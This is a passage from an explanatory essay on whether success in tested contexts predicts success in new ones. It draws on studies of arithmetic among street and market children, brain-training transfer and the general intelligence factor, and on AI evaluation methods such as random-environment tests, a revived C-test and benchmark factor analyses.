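If some contexts in the new pool could never have come up in the old one, no value of B is large enough, and the old test results give no upper limit on how often the agent fails in them. If these contexts make up only 5 per cent of the new pool, they can add at most 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. But the old test results can't show how common they will be.

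Even a complete record of the old contexts may not be enough to predict success in new ones. *Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that adds five-digit numbers perfectly but fails with six digits, because it has matched a pattern in its training data instead of learning addition. In the paper's theory, a learner knows which rules are possible, sees the right answer to every case in a growing region, and has to find the rule that is right everywhere. If there are finitely many rules and the order in which cases appear is fixed, some finite region is always enough to find it. But no single size of region is enough for every order. With three different yes-or-no rules and infinitely many cases, at least two of the rules agree on each case, so some pair must agree on infinitely many cases. An order could start with any number of those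 cases, and the learner could not tell from them which of the two rules was right.

Knowing that some rule works in both the old and the new contexts gives little assurance that an agent will succeed in the new ones, because the agent may have succeeded so far by following a different rule. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) covers proofs that a learner can fail even when such a rule exists and the right answer to each case has not changed.

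### Reasons to expect success in new contexts

An agent's success in tested contexts is grounds for expecting success in contexts that could not have come up before only if there is reason to think that the new contexts share structure with the tested ones, or that whatever produced the agent's success will work there too.

*Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026) assumes one kind of shared structure, in which each new task combines parts the learner already knows, the parts interact simply, and a small change in the task changes the right answers only a little. Someone who has translated French letters and German contracts might then manage a French contract. The learner still could not do a "completely alien" task. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) similarly explains how a model could combine what different experts know to answer questions that none of the experts it learned from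 could. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports on a method that predicts success on unfamiliar tasks from a profile of a system's abilities. The method assumes that new tasks draw on the same abilities as old ones.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers goals with several stages, such as reaching one place and then another. It proves that an agent which does nearly as well as possible on a suitable set of these goals must contain a model of its environment, in the sense that one can work out from its choices how likely each action is to lead to each result. The method is to offer the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. A competent agent pursues the one it is more likely to achieve, so its choices under different odds can be used to estimate the probabilities.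 If an action has a 50 per cent chance of some result, and the agent's success rate is at least 90 per cent of the best possible on goals of up to 51 stages, the estimate will be within about 10 percentage points. With goals of up to 501 stages, it will be within about 3.

An accurate model is in principle enough to plan for any goal in the same environment. Success at a few well-chosen goals can therefore imply that the agent has the knowledge it needs for untested ones. Richens and colleagues don't claim that the agent uses the model to plan. Their proof requires an environment that doesn't change, that the agent can observe completely, and in which it can always get back to where it was, even after a mistake.

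An agent needs more knowledge to succeed in a new environment than to pursue a new goal in a familiar one. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, shows that an agent that copes with a wide enough range of changes must have learned what causes what. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025), by Bellot, Richens and Everitt, gives an example of why success under familiar conditions is not evidence of this causal knowledge. A medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. It then gets patients who take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two different causal models fit all observations so far but make opposite predictions about the new patients.

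| Chance of a good outcome | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Present patients, on either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

If the first model is true and the AI has learned the second, it will make the best choice for every present patient and the wrong one for every patient on the second drug. An observer can't tell from the AI's record which model it has learned. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer who knows only that some part of the environment has changed can't use the AI's past behaviour to rule out any decision it might make. The observer can narrow down the AI's choices more if the new conditions were already common in the old environment, or if they have watched the AI in several environments.

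### Who chooses the test contexts

The formula for random samples is the easiest of these results to apply, but few tests meet its conditions. Nobody has a list of all contexts to sample from, and testers prefer those that are inexpensive to set up, quick to score and safe to repeat. They are therefore unlikely to test how someone copes with two winters on the ice as food runs out.

Drawing questions at random from a large bank only partly solves this. An agent's results on 1,000 questions from a bank of 50,000 show how it would do on the rest, but whoever wrote the bank decided what it covers. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, test AI systems with batteries that psychologists designed for people. A question that every adult can answer doesn't help distinguish one adult from another, so such a battery may leave out easy things that a machine gets wrong. Psychologists can leave these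 out when testing people because human abilities tend to be correlated, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no reason to assume the same of machines.

Developers can also affect the sample once a test is public, by adjusting a system until it does well. This is like trying many agents and reporting the best.

After the test, people also choose where to use an agent. If they give it only the jobs it has done well before, its work is easier than the test and it may do better than its score. An opponent instead looks for contexts in which it fails, as ordinary players did with OpenAI Five.

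## Studies of people: skills that stay in one context and scores that go together

Training people in one skill rarely makes them better at unrelated ones, yet people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The first finding suggests that human abilities are confined to particular contexts, and the second that people bring something useful to all of them. Both findings are well supported, and they are compatible because someone can score higher than other people on many tests even if training on one of those tests would not improve their scores on the rest.

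### Street vendors in Recife

In *Mathematics in the Streets and in Schools*, Carraher, Carraher and Schliemann (1985) studied four boys and a girl, aged 9 to 15, who sold goods on the streets of Recife, Brazil. The children had one to eight years of schooling. An interviewer posed as a customer and asked what various purchases would cost and how much change was due. Within a week, the same interviewer gave each child a formal test with the same numbers and operations.

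The children correctly answered 98.2 per cent of the 63 questions they were asked in the street. In the 99-question formal test, they got 73.7 per cent of the word problems right but only 36.8 per cent of the sums without a story. The formal test always came second, so any benefit from practice should have narrowed the gap. The children also had pencil and paper for it. In the street they worked in their heads and multiplied by repeated addition, but in the test they tried to follow the written routines from school and often confused the addition routine with the multiplication routine.

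The formal test included word problems, and putting a sum into a short story doubled the children's success rate. Leaving the street therefore can't explain the whole drop, because the wording of the question was also part of the context that mattered for these children.

Five children are too few to show how common the pattern is. In *School mathematics and its everyday other?*, Greiffenhagen and Sharrock (2014) credit research on everyday arithmetic with correcting outdated ideas about reasoning, but they doubt some of the theoretical conclusions researchers have drawn from it.

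### Market children and schoolchildren in India

Abhijit Banerjee, Esther Duflo and colleagues published a much larger study in *Nature* in 2025 that also tested whether school arithmetic works in a market. According to The Hechinger Report, their staff bought goods from more than 1,400 child sellers in Delhi and Kolkata. In a typical purchase, they asked for 800 grams of potatoes at 20 rupees a kilogram and 1.4 kilograms of onions at 15 rupees a kilogram, and paid the 37-rupee total with a 200-rupee note.

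MIT News' *Study in India shows kids use different math skills at work* reports that 201 working children in Kolkata solved such problems 95 to 98 per cent of the time by the second try. On a written test from a national survey, only 32 per cent could divide a three-digit number by a one-digit number, and 54 per cent could do two subtractions with two-digit numbers.

*The Untapped Math Skills of Working Children in India*, an earlier working paper on the Kolkata children by Banerjee, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, examines several simpler explanations. In case the children had memorised common prices, the shoppers asked for unusual quantities and made three different purchases from each child. Other people helped in at most 5 per cent of the purchases, and no child used pencil and paper. The children did no better when an interviewer read similar sums aloud, so poor reading wasn't the explanation.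 Only 43 per cent got a spoken subtraction right, and only 3 per cent a spoken division.

Banerjee and colleagues acknowledge that the market and written problems were not exactly equivalent. Working out a bill takes multiplication and addition, while the written test used subtraction and division. The sample also favoured children who were good at arithmetic, because 84 of the 285 children whom the shoppers approached left or declined before the end, and these 84 had made more mistakes in the market than those who stayed.

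The later work in Delhi dealt with some of this by giving problems of similar difficulty to children who worked in markets and to schoolchildren who did not. More than 200 children took part in this comparison.

| Problem | Market children correct | Schoolchildren correct |
|---|---|---|
| Market purchase, limited time, no paper | 85% | 10% |
| Division and subtraction with pencil and paper | 45% | 59% |
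| Word problem about buying two vegetables, no aids | About a third | Under 1% |

Each group did better on its own kind of problem, so the results can't simply mean that one kind was harder or that one group was better at arithmetic. In another test, 96 per cent of 200 schoolchildren solved typical problems on paper, but only 60 per cent could do so in a pretend market, even with paper and unlimited time.

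The two groups used different methods. To multiply 490 by 20, a market child might multiply 500 by 20 and take away 200, while a schoolchild was more likely to use the full written procedure. Banerjee says the schoolchildren had difficulty because "they learned an algorithm but didn't understand it".

The market children's score of 45 per cent on paper, not much below the schoolchildren's 59 per cent, doesn't show that market practice had taught them written arithmetic, because most had been to school. In the Kolkata sample, where all the children worked in markets, 45 per cent of those still in school could do the written division, compared with 3 per cent of those who were not. This difference may partly reflect which children stay in school.

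Some skill did carry over. When the interviewers asked about imaginary purchases of goods the children did not sell, about half the answers were right by the second try. *Candy Selling and Math Learning*, a study of Brazilian children who sell sweets, similarly finds that sellers who have been to school use a little of their school mathematics at work.

Banerjee and colleagues find it puzzling that children who fail with a method taught at school don't then try the one they use at work. A child who can subtract 37 from 200 for a customer might well be able to do it on paper if someone suggested thinking of it as making change. In that case the child has the ability, and the wording of the problem only affects whether the child uses it. But a teacher or employer predicting the child's performance still needs to know how the problem will be worded.

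### Training one skill to improve others

Psychologists call it near transfer when learning one skill improves a closely related skill, and far transfer when it improves a skill that has little in common with the first. If learning algebra made someone better at geometry, that would be near transfer, and if it made them better at Chinese, that would be far transfer. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth proposed that transfer depends on how many elements two tasks share, which would make far transfer rare.

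Sellers of "brain training" have hoped that memory exercises improve a mental resource that people use everywhere. If they did, they would also improve reasoning, language and schoolwork. *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) tested this by combining 14 meta-analyses, each of which had combined the results of many experiments. The data came from 332 samples and 21,968 people, who had trained their working memory, played video games, or learned music or chess, among other things.

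They measured in standard deviations how much more the trained people improved than the comparison groups. On an IQ scale, one standard deviation is 15 points.

| Outcome | All studies, uncorrected | Active comparison groups, corrected for missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Memory tests after working-memory training | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Less related tests, after any training | 0.12 | 0.00 |

An active comparison group does some other demanding activity, so its members may also expect to improve. The correction accounts for experiments that found no effect and were not published. The far-transfer effect would be less than 2 IQ points even without these precautions, and it disappears when they are applied.

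The estimate of exactly zero calls for some caution. When the main statistical test found no clear effect, Sala and colleagues generally chose whichever corrected estimate was closest to zero, which tends to make the results smaller and more alike. The corrected averages for the ten combinations of training and age group lie between −0.03 and 0.02, a narrower range than sampling error alone would normally produce. For chess, only three samples had an active comparison group. The evidence is therefore stronger for a very small average effect than for the claim that no programme has any effect.

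In 2019, 48 researchers argued that kinds of training differ and that each should have its own pattern of effects. Gobet and Sala (2022) reply in *Cognitive Training* that this is a hypothesis to test, and that the differences in effect between programmes are no larger than chance would produce. They add that some experiments will find a significant benefit even if the true effect is zero. The typical study was also too small, with about 20 people per group, when detecting a plausible effect of 0.3 would take about 175.

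### A reading programme that raised maths scores

Longer programmes in schools have had better results. Gilbert and Kim (2026), in *Mapping the Mechanisms of Interdisciplinary Learning Transfer from Reading to Math Achievement*, analyse a trial that randomly assigned 30 American schools to use a reading programme or carry on as usual. The programme taught young children to read through connected lessons on science and social studies. The treatment group received it in the first three grades, and the control group also received it in third grade because of the pandemic. The treatment group later did better in reading, and was still ahead on the state maths test 14 months after the programme ended.

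Gilbert and Kim estimate that about half of the maths gain came through better reading. Broad reading tests accounted for this better than tests of the texts and topics the children studied. The maths test consisted mostly of word problems, such as one about a cafeteria manager who orders 1,251 cartons of milk on Monday and 879 fewer on Thursday. A child has to understand the problem before subtracting, so reading and this kind of maths share an important element. The result is evidence of transfer between school subjects, but it also fits Thorndike and Woodworth's old theory. Gilbert and Kim have not identified what caused the other half of the gain.

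The trial makes it harder to accept Sala and colleagues' broader conclusion that a "lack of generalization" is a constant feature of human cognition. It doesn't refute the meta-analysis, which covers a different and usually much shorter kind of training. Gilbert and Kim also cite a 2018 meta-analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob, which found that an extra year of education raises intelligence test scores by about 1 to 5 IQ points. Whether this is far transfer depends on how closely the tests resemble schoolwork.

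### How psychologists extract a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared pupils' marks in different subjects with one another and with their ability to tell musical notes apart. A correlation of 1 means two sets of scores rise together exactly, and 0 means they show no such tendency. Marks in classics correlated 0.83 with marks in French, 0.70 with marks in mathematics and 0.66 with the ability to tell notes apart. Researchers have since found positive correlations among mental tests of almost every kind.

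Spearman proposed that each score reflects a general factor, g, and something specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, the correlation between two tests equals the product of their loadings.

Suppose vocabulary correlates 0.56 with arithmetic and 0.48 with pattern puzzles, and arithmetic correlates 0.42 with the puzzles. The loading of vocabulary is then

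√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = 0.8

The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for the puzzles. Multiplying each pair of loadings reproduces the three correlations, since 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Squaring a loading gives the share of the differences in scores that g accounts for. This is 64 per cent for vocabulary, 49 per cent for arithmetic and 36 per cent for the puzzles, or about half on average.

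Three tests can't show that one factor is enough, because three loadings can usually be chosen to fit any three positive correlations. Adding a fourth test makes the idea testable. If its loading is 0.5, it should correlate 0.40 with vocabulary, 0.35 with arithmetic and 0.30 with the puzzles. If it correlates 0.60 with arithmetic instead, the two tests must have something else in common, such as skill with numbers. Large sets of tests usually need several narrower factors of this kind. These factors also correlate, and psychologists extract g from their correlations.

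### How skills can fail to transfer while scores correlate

Correlations depend on how people differ from one another, and are unaffected if everyone's score falls by the same amount. Here are three imaginary children, before and after a year of work in a market:

| Child | Market before | School test before | Market after | School test after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | 60 | 20 | 80 | 20 |
| Bina | 70 | 30 | 90 | 30 |
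| Chitra | 80 | 40 | 100 | 40 |

The correlation between market and school scores is 1 in both years, so anyone who knew that Chitra was the best in the market could predict that she would be the best at school. But each child initially scored 40 points lower on the school test than in the market, and a year's practice in the market did not transfer to school, where no one's score improved.

Results from a reasoning puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason show a similar pattern. Four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule is that a card with an A must have a 3 on its back. People are asked which cards could break the rule. Most choose the A, often with the 3, but only 10 to 20 per cent correctly choose the cards showing A and 7. When the puzzle concerns a familiar situation, more than 75 per cent solve it.

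The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes a larger test of this kind in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* He and his colleagues gave people 70 problems. Some used arbitrary rules, such as "If the soda is diet, then it has to be in a purple container", while others concerned avoiding danger or detecting cheats. People found the problems with arbitrary rules much harder, but those who were more accurate on one kind of problem tended to be more accurate on the others, and accuracy on every kind correlated with g.

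The same distinction explains why chess seems to make people cleverer. *Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) notes that chess masters and expert musicians seem to be more intelligent than average, but that better-designed experiments find smaller benefits from teaching children chess or music. People who learn quickly may be more likely to become good at chess, and they may be good at other things for the same reason, without transferring anything from chess.

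### What scores predict outside the test

Test scores predict school grades quite well. In a 2015 meta-analysis, Bettina Roth and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.54 between the two, after correcting for measurement error and for samples with too narrow a range of ability.

The correlation with performance at work is weaker, and researchers dispute how much weaker. For many years the standard figure was 0.51, from a 1998 review by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter. In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31. If scores and performance follow the usual bell-shaped distributions, a correlation of 0.51 means that about 67 per cent of people who score in the top half on the test are also in the top half for performance. With a correlation of 0.31, about 60 per cent are, compared with 50 per cent for a useless test.

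The dispute is about how to account for people missing from the studies. Employers don't hire most of the applicants who do badly on a hiring test, so researchers can compare only the good scorers with one another, which lowers the correlation between test scores and job performance. If the correlation among employees is 0.25 and applicants' scores are spread 1.5 times as widely, the standard correction raises it to 0.36. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier reviews applied large corrections of this kind to studies where they weren't warranted. In many studies, researchers had tested existing employees who were hired in some other way, so the test itself had excluded nobody.

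Critics, including In-Sue Oh, Huy Le and Philip Roth, reply that such employees are still a selected group. Interviews and school qualifications may have excluded people who would have scored badly, and weak performers may have left. The critics therefore think the uncorrected figure is too low. Sackett and his colleagues answer that indirect selection has little effect unless the old hiring method correlated strongly with the test. Many of the original studies did not record the facts about hiring needed to settle this, so 0.31 may be somewhat low. But the old figure relied on corrections that nobody had justified for most of the data. In 2024, Sackett and another group of colleagues examined studies from this century and found a figure of only 0.22.

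In the 2022 ranking, structured interviews came first, with a correlation of 0.42. Tests of job knowledge reached 0.40, and work samples reached 0.33, slightly ahead of general mental tests. Methods close to the job therefore did at least as well as a test designed to be independent of any job. But a test of job knowledge isn't useful for people who haven't learned the job yet, and a general test may still help there.

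Scores also predict outcomes other than performance on tasks. Nearly every child born in Scotland in 1936 took an intelligence test at age 11. Catherine Calvin and colleagues reported in 2017 that a score one standard deviation higher was associated with about a 25 per cent lower risk of dying from coronary heart disease by age 79. Higher scorers may have smoked less or had safer jobs, so the connection could be quite indirect.

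### Explaining g without a general ability

A factor summarises correlations that could have several different causes. Kaufman thinks it highly unlikely that g comes from a single process. He mentions the possibility that harmful mutations or problems in development affect many mental mechanisms at once. Scurvy would have had a comparable effect on Franklin's crew. The healthier men would have done better at hunting, hauling and navigation alike, and a statistician would have found a general factor even if the three skills had nothing else in common.

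Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed the theory of mutualism in 2006. In this theory, abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes it easier to follow an argument, and following arguments teaches new words. With two such abilities, each might end up at its own natural limit plus half the level of the other.

| Child | Limits for vocabulary and reasoning | Final vocabulary and reasoning |
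|---|---|---|
| First | 3 and 3 | 6 and 6 |
| Second | 3 and 6 | 8 and 10 |
| Third | 6 and 3 | 10 and 8 |
| Fourth | 6 and 6 | 12 and 12 |

The limits are uncorrelated, but the final abilities have a correlation of 0.8. A general factor has appeared even though the children began with no general ability.

But mutualism requires some transfer between abilities. In this example, raising a child's limit for vocabulary by 3 would also raise reasoning by 2. The failure of brain training is therefore evidence against a strong version of the theory, in which the benefits appear within weeks. The theory could still be right if improving one ability slowly improves others during childhood, and the reading trial somewhat supports that version.

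Process overlap theory, which Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway published in 2016, doesn't depend on transfer of this kind. According to the theory, each test uses several mental processes, and different tests share some of them, especially those that control attention. In a simple example, which is closer to an older theory by Godfrey Thomson, vocabulary uses processes 1 and 2, arithmetic uses 2 and 3, and puzzles use 1 and 3. If the processes are independent and equally important, every pair of tests correlates 0.5 and each test has a loading of about 0.71 on a general factor, even though no process is involved in all three tests.

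Kovács and Conway add that a weakness in a shared process can act as a bottleneck. Someone with excellent spatial skills may fail a spatial puzzle because they lose track of the instructions, and fail a verbal one for the same reason. They treat g as an index of how well the shared processes work, not as something in the head that causes good scores.

All of these theories predict a correlation across people, so the correlation alone can't show which one is right. For the same reason, the existence of g doesn't establish that each person has a single general ability. An employer can use the scores to make predictions whichever theory is right, as long as the new applicants resemble the people in the studies.

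### Whether g measures only classroom performance

Barack and Jaegle's claim that g reflects only a disposition to do well in classroom-like settings is too strong if they mean that g is uninformative elsewhere. Scores have a modest correlation of 0.2 or 0.3 with performance at work, which can include tasks that are not much like an exam, such as repairing an engine or calming a customer. They could answer that many modern jobs are full of forms, instructions and deadlines, which is fair for office work. But if "classroom-like" includes every setting in which the scores predict something, the claim is true by definition and not very informative.

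The claim is more plausible as a warning about comparing people from different backgrounds. In Delhi, the schoolchildren would rank above the market children on a written test and below them on a test in the market, so neither ranking would be a neutral measure of who was better at arithmetic. These averages do not show whether the children in each group who calculated quickest also did best on paper, so they are not evidence against g within either group.

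In 2001, Sternberg and colleagues tested 85 children in rural Kenya on their knowledge of the herbal medicines that villagers used to treat common illnesses. Children who knew more about the medicines tended to do worse on tests of vocabulary and school achievement. The researchers suggested that families invested in either schooling or local skills because few of them expected a child to need both. Learning one left less time for the other, and this could outweigh the effect of any general ability that helps with both.

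The Kenyan study is small and concerns one kind of knowledge, while the evidence for positive correlations between test scores is very broad. For a 2019 review, Russell Warne and Cassidy Burningham collected data on more than 50,000 people in 31 non-Western countries. They found a general factor, g, in 94 of 97 samples, so g is not unique to Western classrooms. But nearly all of these data come from formal mental tests, and even if g appears in such tests everywhere, it could still poorly predict who knows which plant to use for a fever.

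## Tests of AI systems in many contexts

Researchers can give an AI system thousands of test questions in a day. They can also reset it and repeat the test with different tools, whereas a person would remember the first attempt. It is therefore easier with AI systems than with people to cover many contexts and to separate what the agent contributes from what the context contributes.

### Drawing environments at random

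One way to test for success in all contexts is to sample them at random. Legg and Joel Veness tried this in 2011 in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. They generated random programs in a tiny programming language and used each program as an environment. A given long program is less likely to come up than a given short one, because more symbols have to appear in the right order. Short programs therefore count for more without anyone calculating their Kolmogorov complexity, and the average reward over many programs approximates Legg and Hutter's weighted sum.

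Each program received the agent's actions and returned an observation and a reward from −100 to 100. Legg and Veness discarded programs that took more than 1,000 steps to respond. They ran each remaining program twice, the second time with the sign of each reward reversed, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the order Legg and Veness expected. The random agent scored lowest, just below a program that tracks only the average reward from each action. Three versions of Q-learning, a standard method that learns from experience how valuable each action is in each situation, scored higher. MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. But it learned slowly and no longer ranked first in shorter trials, so the ranking depended on the length of the trial.

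The results stayed much the same when Legg and Veness made small changes to the language. They count this as only one piece of evidence against the worry about reference machines, because they tried only one machine and minor variations on it.

Unlike most tests, Legg and Veness's test draws its contexts at random from a clearly defined pool, but hardly anyone needs an agent that can handle those contexts. Each context is a computer program, and almost 40 per cent of the programs were ten symbols long or shorter. Legg and Veness found the very shortest programs uninteresting and many of the 30-symbol programs incomprehensible.

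### Twenty people and a learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave people and a Q-learning program the same test. Each of its seven environments had three to nine connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved through the cells in the same repeating pattern, one leaving rewards and the other punishments. Players had to work out which was which and where Good would go next. Moving at random would earn zero on average.

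The 20 people, doctoral students and staff at a university department, averaged 0.237 on a scale from −1 to 1, and the program averaged 0.259. The difference was not statistically significant, and with so few people the results are consistent with anything from a lead of about 0.09 for the program to a lead of about 0.05 for the people. The researchers had also tried 400 settings for the program in similar environments and picked the best, which gave it some advantage.

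Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that their test was probably not general enough, since they didn't consider Q-learning very intelligent. They blamed the test for giving simple patterns the most weight, which left little room for social skills or knowledge built up over time, and wanted a weighting that included more of both. Legg and Veness suspected that the environments were too random in structure, which suits algorithms better than people.

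Both explanations are plausible, but Insa-Cabrera and colleagues rejected a weighting because its ranking disagreed with their view of who was more intelligent. That is a fair objection by Carnap's standards, since a definition should stay close to ordinary usage. However, if researchers adjust the weighting until people score higher than Q-learning, the score is no longer independent evidence that people are more intelligent.

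### A language model as the reference machine

A newer test replaces the tiny programming language with a language model. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) revives the C-test, a 1998 test in which the agent continues a series of letters. The old test included a series only if all its short explanations gave the same next letter. It would exclude a, b, b, c, c, for example, because the next letter is c if the nth letter of the alphabet appears n times, but d if every letter after a appears twice.

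The new series also draw on general knowledge. One gives the first letter of each chemical element's symbol: H, H, L, B, B, C and so on. On a very simple machine, a program for this series would have to contain the periodic table. A language model can already reproduce the table, so a short hint in English is enough to generate the series.

The difficulty of a series is the size in bits of the smallest known hint that lets the reference model continue it, plus the base-2 logarithm of the number of tokens, or word fragments, that the model uses. A word adds fewer bits to the hint if the model gives it a higher probability after reading the series. If the three words of a hint have probabilities of 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2, the hint's size is 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 bits. If the model then uses 1,024 tokens, that adds 10 bits, for a difficulty of 16.

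Hernández-Orallo's system generated 151 series, of which 51 passed every check when Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, was the reference machine. Twelve models then had to supply the next five terms without a hint. They did worse on more difficult series, with a rank correlation of −0.79 between difficulty and success. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had an estimated success rate of two-thirds at a difficulty of 129 bits and one-third at 190 bits. The hardest series had a difficulty of 380 bits.

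Simpler measures of difficulty did nearly as well. Leaving out the number of tokens gave a correlation of −0.78, and measuring difficulty from the visible part of the series, without any hint, gave −0.68. So the test orders problems sensibly, but the results are only modest evidence for the formula.

Hernández-Orallo repeated the analysis with two other reference models, which is a practical check on the worry that the choice of reference machine decides the ranking. The fitted curves imply that six of the twelve models would succeed half the time at these levels of difficulty, in bits:

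| Model tested | Qwen3-14B as reference | Qwen3-8B as reference | Phi-4 as reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 160 | 239 | 152 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 151 | 221 | 153 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 144 | 205 | 142 |
| GPT-5 nano | 110 | 173 | 107 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 87 | 121 | 78 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 77 | 125 | 98 |

The numbers change a good deal, and those above 190 in the middle column are extrapolations beyond the hardest series. But the order hardly changes. The only swaps are between the top two, which are practically tied when they trade places, and between the bottom two. These swaps don't resemble the reversals that Leike and Hutter constructed.

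The three reference models probably learned from similar text, though, so their agreement isn't very surprising. A model trained on the texts of another culture might rank the agents differently. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the series are in English and mostly reflect Western culture. The series also don't require an agent to explore or act, which was Legg and Veness's objection to the original C-test.

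### One factor in model scores

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks that developers use to compare models. Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, much as people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests and found an average correlation of 0.73. A single factor accounted for about 66 per cent of the variation in scores. Krakauer (2026) explains in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that Ilić and Gignac interpret this factor as achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembles acquired knowledge and they found little evidence of reasoning about unfamiliar problems.

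Later analyses also find one dominant factor, but their estimates of its size differ. It accounts for about half of the variation in Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, almost 70 per cent in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), and 75 per cent in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), which covers 156 models. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many*, gets 79 per cent for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks. Krakauer gets 90 per cent for 19 models on five benchmarks, and gives 40 to 60 per cent as the typical figure for people.

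Some studies find more than one factor. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, describes an earlier analysis of 29 models that found separate factors for comprehension, language modelling and reasoning. Zhu points out that the number of factors found depends partly on the rule for deciding how many to keep.

Correlations between benchmarks are high partly because researchers compare old models with new ones. Suppose models from 2023 average 30 points on each of two benchmarks, and an equal number of models from 2026 average 80 on each. Within each year, the standard deviation is 5 points on both benchmarks and the two scores are uncorrelated. The correlation across all the models is still 0.96. Epoch AI warns of this effect in its own data, where the median correlation is 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks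 in the same category.

Zhu tried to correct for release date by removing the part of each model's score that it predicts. The main factor's share of what the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent. With so few models the estimate is uncertain, and the true drop could be anywhere from zero to more than 30 percentage points. Psychologists avoid a similar problem by comparing children with others of the same age. But Zhu notes that the correction also removes real progress. Better training that improves a model at everything is a general improvement, even if it comes with a later release date.

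Krakauer argues that the general factor has recently weakened. On four benchmarks, it accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in scores among models from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64 per cent among those released from September 2024, when models began to reason at length before answering. The second figure comes from just four models. With so few, the main component would typically capture around 60 per cent of the variation even if scores on the four tests were unrelated, so it is hard to conclude anything from the 64 per cent. Krakauer also describes the result as provisional.

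Scores on some benchmarks are a good guide to which models will do better on others. Zhu took four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work or require many steps with tools, and predicted models' results on each one from their results on the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77 per cent of the differences between models. Using three factors instead raised this to 81 per cent, but the advantage disappeared with another prediction method. By comparison, people's test scores explain only about a tenth of the differences in their job performance (a correlation of 0.31). However, Zhu predicted results on another benchmark, not in actual work, and the eleven predictors included the other work benchmarks.

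One factor can explain the differences between models even if every model is far better at one kind of task than at another, as with the three imaginary market children. So it is consistent to attribute only one to three underlying abilities to such uneven models, though the ADeLe Team, a group that develops a different way of testing models, disagrees. The team's stronger criticism is that factor analysis can't detect an ability that every model in the group has, or that every model lacks, because there are no differences to analyse. A factor found in one generation of models may therefore be missing from the next.

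### Predicting success on a new task

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) try to predict which questions a given model will get right, which a ranking of models doesn't show. They defined 18 scales to rate what each question demands, such as logical reasoning, attention, or knowledge of the social sciences. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand. A language model rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every scale.

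A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it gets about half the questions right. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires levels of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, and the levels also show why, since the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate program for each of 15 models to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's ratings. They measured how often each program gave a higher chance to a question the model got right than to one it got wrong. Random guessing would score 0.5. They compared these programs with a language model they trained to make the same predictions from the question's text, and with a simpler program that used numerical summaries of the words.

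| Questions | From demand ratings | Trained language model | From word summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

All three methods work on familiar tasks, but only the demand ratings remain reasonably accurate on new benchmarks. The chances of success they predicted differed from the actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average. This is some of the best evidence that success in tested contexts can be a reason to expect success in new ones, if one knows what the contexts have in common.

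The new benchmarks still consisted of written questions, however, and Zhou and colleagues excluded robots and systems that handle images. Accuracy also fell more for the strongest model, OpenAI's o1, which reasons before answering. It fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71 on new benchmarks, compared with a fall from 0.88 to 0.83 for GPT-4o. Zhou and colleagues think they had too few very hard questions. Since o1 already answered 84 per cent correctly, the same questions would be even less useful for distinguishing what the much stronger models of 2026 can and can't do.

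The ratings also show why two benchmarks with similar names may give different results. The ADeLe Team, which includes the same researchers, compared the abilities 14 benchmarks are supposed to measure with those they do measure. For nine of them, the two sets of abilities did not overlap. Cambridge Judge Business School reports that the research may also explain why people disagree about whether AI can reason. Tests can require very different levels of reasoning, so a model may pass one and fail another.

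### Unevenness within one model

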